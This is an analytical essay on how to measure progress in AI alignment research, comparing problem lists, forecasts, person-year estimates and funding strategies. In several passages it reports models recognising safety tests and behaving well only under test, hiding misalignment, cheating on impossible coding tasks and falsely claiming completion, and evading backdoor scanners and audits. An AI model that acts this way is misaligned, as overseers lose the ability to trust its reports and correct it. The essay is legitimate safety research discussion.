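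Neuroscience is a closer comparison, since its researchers also rely on experiments to study networks that nobody designed in detail. Adolphs (2015), in *The Unsolved Problems of Neuroscience*, sorts problems by when people might solve them. Some are solved or soon will be, such as mapping the connections in a tiny worm's nervous system. Others should be solvable within 50 years, or at some unknown date. Still others may never be solved, including why conscious experience arises. Adolphs also asks what would count as an explanation of how the brain works. Interpretability researchers face almost the same question about artificial networks, so the lack of an agreed answer does not by itself make their field less mature than neuroscience.

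Sorting problems by forecast solution date gives different information from sorting them by status. A problem with a partly working method can still be 50 years from a solution, and one without an approach might need only a single good idea. A forecast is also useful because people can check it later. No comparable set of dates exists for the three alignment lists.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that rigour means deduction from axioms in mathematics but demanding experiments in the natural sciences. The experimental standard is fairer to most of alignment. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, finds modern AI research weak at prediction even by that standard. Most predictions about deep learning hold only in settings much like those researchers have already tried, whereas the same law of gravity applies to a falling stone and to the Moon.

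These comparisons can't supply a threshold for maturity, such as a minimum working share. They do show that a field can be mature with a low share and an empty "settled" row, because mathematics had both in the summer of 1900. A better sign of maturity is how quickly specialists can agree on whether someone has solved a problem. They needed a day to judge a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't yet have a test for judging an explanation of what part of a language model does.

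### Progress that makes a field look worse

Many problems become visible only after people have made substantial progress, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns readers not to assume that an area with few listed problems is well developed. People may understand the area too poorly to identify its problems.

The same effect can lower the share of problems that have a partly working method. Suppose a field has ten known problems and five have such a method. Research then reveals ten more problems, of which only two do. The share falls from 50% to 35%, although researchers have lost no methods and know more than before.

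Scoring the same list at two dates avoids this, because newly discovered problems can't lower the share. But a fixed list goes out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often recognise Anthropic's safety tests as tests, which may explain part of its good behaviour on them. This problem hardly arose with 2021 models. If six such new problems joined the 2021 list and none had a partly working method, its working share in late 2026 would be 25% instead of 36%. It is best to report both figures, because the fixed list measures progress on known problems and the updated one measures how much remains.

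New kinds of model can also make an old problem obsolete. Researchers once worried about how to convey human values to a system that learned only by trial and error in a simulated world. Language models learn much about those values from their training text, so the remaining difficulty is getting them to act on those values. If researchers dropped the old problem as badly posed, its status would be "ruled out" and the working share would not rise, even though the field would be better off.

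### Whether current methods will keep working

Almost every "partly working" score rests on tests of models that people can still supervise. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. He considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but their developers can read what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable, change the training and check again. They will lose that ability when a system's work becomes too complex for them to judge.

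The misaligned models of 2025 were also bad at hiding their misalignment. They often wrote their real reasons in their visible reasoning, and researchers could provoke the bad behaviour with invented scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe by three routes:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 |
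|---|---|
| Training on text alone | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character already latent in the model | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long projects in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% |

Hubinger has since lowered the first estimate to between 1% and 5% because of new evidence. The third route, training on long projects, remains the most worrying, though developers had done little of it by late 2025. Such training rewards a system for acquiring money and influence. A system that came to want these for itself would have a reason to behave well until it was in use.

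Other researchers are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. Garriga-Alonso argues that models improve gradually and that no single new model will be able to take control, so developers can learn from repeated failures. Aligned models could also help people supervise slightly more capable ones.

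This plan works only if every step succeeds. If each generation had a 98% chance of being aligned well enough to supervise the next, the chance that 20 generations would all succeed would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A misaligned model that helped to build its successor might also pass on its aims, so a failure could be hard to reverse. Researchers disagree about how large the steps will be. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while growth in scores that combine many benchmarks has for years been closer to linear.

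A scorer can respond by asking what each method depends on. A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so the progress on cyber defence should last as models become more capable. Backdoor scanners, audits for loopholes and tests for hazardous abilities work less well against a model that can evade them, and calibration depends on a model reporting its confidence honestly. On the 2021 list, that leaves one problem in 14 (7%) with a method that should clearly last, the same figure a strict reader would reach. Interpretability may fare better than tests of behaviour. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can behave better when people test it, but may be no better at avoiding thinking about what it is doing.

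Estimates of the danger can also change while the problems' statuses stay the same. David Dalrymple, who wrote the 2023 list of problems about superintelligence, has lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than expected. A reader who checked only which of the list's 13 problems had been solved would have missed this reason for the change.

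### Problems that nobody can finish

Neither scored list has a settled problem, which may show only that "settled" is the wrong standard. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025) compares alignment to raising children, staying married and running an economy. People manage these things but never finish, because they and their circumstances keep changing. A commenter replied that an automated system that could reliably manage such a task could fairly be called a solution. On that view, developers still have something definite to build, but a single test can't confirm that it works.

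*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a broader case in three steps. First, human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so they aren't a fixed target. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation it encounters. Third, well-aligned systems could still do harm together.

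For the second step, Großmann cites results from computer science. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. For a common type of neural network, no known method can quickly check even simple properties of every network.

These results exclude a general procedure, but people often need only one that works for particular cases, so the listed problems do not move to "ruled out". People still solve particular equations despite Matiyasevich's theorem. Despite the limits on checking programs in general, Claude proved that programs built from 123 software libraries would not crash. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems can have solutions and that the theorems describe worst cases.

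For the third step, Großmann cites a study of groups of agents built from models that had learned to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The groups met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of this kind showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are therefore weak evidence about perfectly aligned systems and better evidence about the systems companies sell. Even a working share of 100% on a list about individual models would leave the risk from groups of agents largely unmeasured.

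For a continuing task, a failure rate is more useful than a "settled" label. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail 100 times a day. That may be tolerable when the failure is bad restaurant advice, but not when it is help with a biological weapon. A field that manages such a problem well has an agreed limit on failures and evidence that systems stay below it. US aviation rules include such a limit, but most AI companies have not set one.

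### Claims that are hard to check

The statuses also depend on researchers being right about their own results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers what could go wrong if AI agents did most alignment research. It argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment of whether the next model is safe.

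Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success, while fuzzy tasks don't. For some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about future ones, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

Shared assumptions matter because tests that rely on them can fail together. Suppose three tests each miss a deceptive model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well throughout, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 5%, and running more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

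Human researchers make such mistakes too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory. Most sciences recover from errors by trying things and seeing what fails, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than human errors, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Models have also misreported much simpler work. In tests the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. This is a reason for caution, but the paper does not measure how often serious errors in alignment research go unnoticed, so it gives no figure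 for correcting a working share.

Scorers can still take precautions, such as requiring a test by someone other than the method's inventors and noting when several scores rely on the same assumption. On the 2025 list, four of the eight "partly working" scores assume that researchers can tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, so a single finding that they can't could overturn all four. Scorers should also give even less weight to the approach share from now on. A language model can write a plausible proposal for every problem on a list in an afternoon, which would raise the share to 100% without any progress on the problems.

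### Years of work as a rival measure

In 2026 an alignment researcher tried to judge the field's progress by counting work instead of problems. The researcher started with a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that ranks how hard alignment might be, from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P vs. NP is the computer science question of whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly. The researcher estimated the effort behind each comparison in person-years (one person working full time for a year).

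| Work | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years, without a solution at the time of the estimate |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The researcher concluded that alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, and that the work is about 10% done. The figure might be 20% if the estimate excludes the laborious checking that comes late in such projects. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, its total effort will be two and a half times as large after five years, and the work would be 25% to 50% done. With growth of 50% a year, the range would be 40% to 80%.

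The researcher called the 10% a gut feeling. It can't be calculated from the person-years already spent, because nobody knows the total needed. If 3,600 person-years were 20% of the work, the total would be 18,000. If 27,000 were 10%, it would be 270,000, which is 15 times as large. The estimates of effort are also uncertain, since they came largely from language models, and two companies' models gave barely overlapping ranges for the same quantity.

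The projection also assumes that progress keeps pace with effort. That assumption can fail, as it has for P versus NP, where thousands of person-years of work have ruled out some approaches but produced no solution. If alignment needs the kind of new idea that P versus NP does, doubling the number of researchers might achieve very little. The researcher doubts that alignment needs one, reasoning that safety in most fields comes from adding and repairing many layers of protection. The projection further assumes that future systems will be based on language models or at least include one. A different kind of AI might bring back problems that language models have made easier.

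The estimate is easy to reconcile with the much higher working share of 36%, because that share counts a partly working method in full even if the method removes only a little of the problem. Assuming all 14 problems on the 2021 list need equal work, the field would be 10% done if each of the five partly working methods had completed 28% of its problem, and 20% done if each had completed 56%. Nobody has measured these fractions, so the apparent agreement only weakly supports either figure.

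Counting work has the advantage of including routine tasks. Most of the effort in steam safety, for example, went into inspecting boilers, which would hardly appear on a list of unsolved problems. So a field could have a partly working method for every problem on its list and still have most of its work ahead.

The researcher judges the field's maturity by other evidence. Alignment now has shared theories that make useful predictions, along with standard tools and experimental methods, so the researcher sees it as acquiring a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, but still considers it a young field.

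### What a funder can do with the statuses

A status describes what is missing, and different gaps call for different kinds of spending.

| Status | What is missing | Suitable spending |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Wider use | Adoption and enforcement, with little research |
| Partly working, with a clear test | People, computing power and repairs | Large and fast |
| Partly working, with a disputed test | Independent evidence | A modest sum for outside testing, then a decision about expansion |
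| Proposed approach | A fair trial | Small trials, with larger grants for those that succeed |
| No approach, but a clear statement of the problem | An idea | Many small exploratory grants |
| No approach and no clear statement | Agreement on what would count as success | Work on definitions and tests |
| Ruled out | A weaker goal that people could reach | A short study to restate the problem |

A funder can check whether a problem is clearly stated by asking two specialists separately what result would count as success. If their answers don't match, a large research programme would probably produce results that only some of the field accepts. Specialists still disagree about what would count as solving two of the problems Hilbert posed in 1900.

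Suppose a funder has $100 million, two years and the 2021 list as it stood in late 2026. The sums here are illustrative. Half the money could go to methods that people can test against a known answer. Cyber defence is the best candidate, because it is short of people to check and repair software, and a funder can hire more of them within months. Microsoft's backdoor scanner could also use a large grant, once outside teams had tried to defeat it and run it on larger models than those in its first tests.

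The eight problems with only a proposed approach deserve small trials before larger grants. Trials at $1 million each would cost $8 million. If two succeed and then receive $10 million each, the total is $28 million. Giving all eight $10 million immediately would cost $80 million and, on the same assumption, still produce two successes. Running trials first takes longer, perhaps by a year, so a funder who expects dangerous systems soon might reasonably skip them for the two or three most important problems.

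Another $15 million could pay for 75 exploratory grants of $200,000 each. If each had a 2% chance of producing a method worth testing, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. The grants need not be limited to problems on the list, because the list omits most problems that nobody could start on.

The last $7 million could go to stating problems better. Value clarification, the only entry on the 2021 list without an approach, isn't ready for ordinary exploratory grants because philosophers and engineers would first have to agree on what a successful answer looks like. A funder who also cared about the 2025 list could spend part of this money on agreed tests of interpretability. The experts who rated research areas in early 2025 considered validation one of the more tractable parts of that field.

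A problem's status doesn't show how important it is, so a funder should decide which problems matter before using this table to decide how to fund them. Some of the most important may need more than research grants. If companies have an accepted method but don't use it, rules or commercial incentives will probably achieve more than another study. Protecting a model's weights from a hostile state might cost more than the whole $100 million.

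The funder should score the list again after each round of grants. A proposed approach that fails its trial keeps its status under the scoring rules, but the next grant for that problem should go to someone with a different idea.
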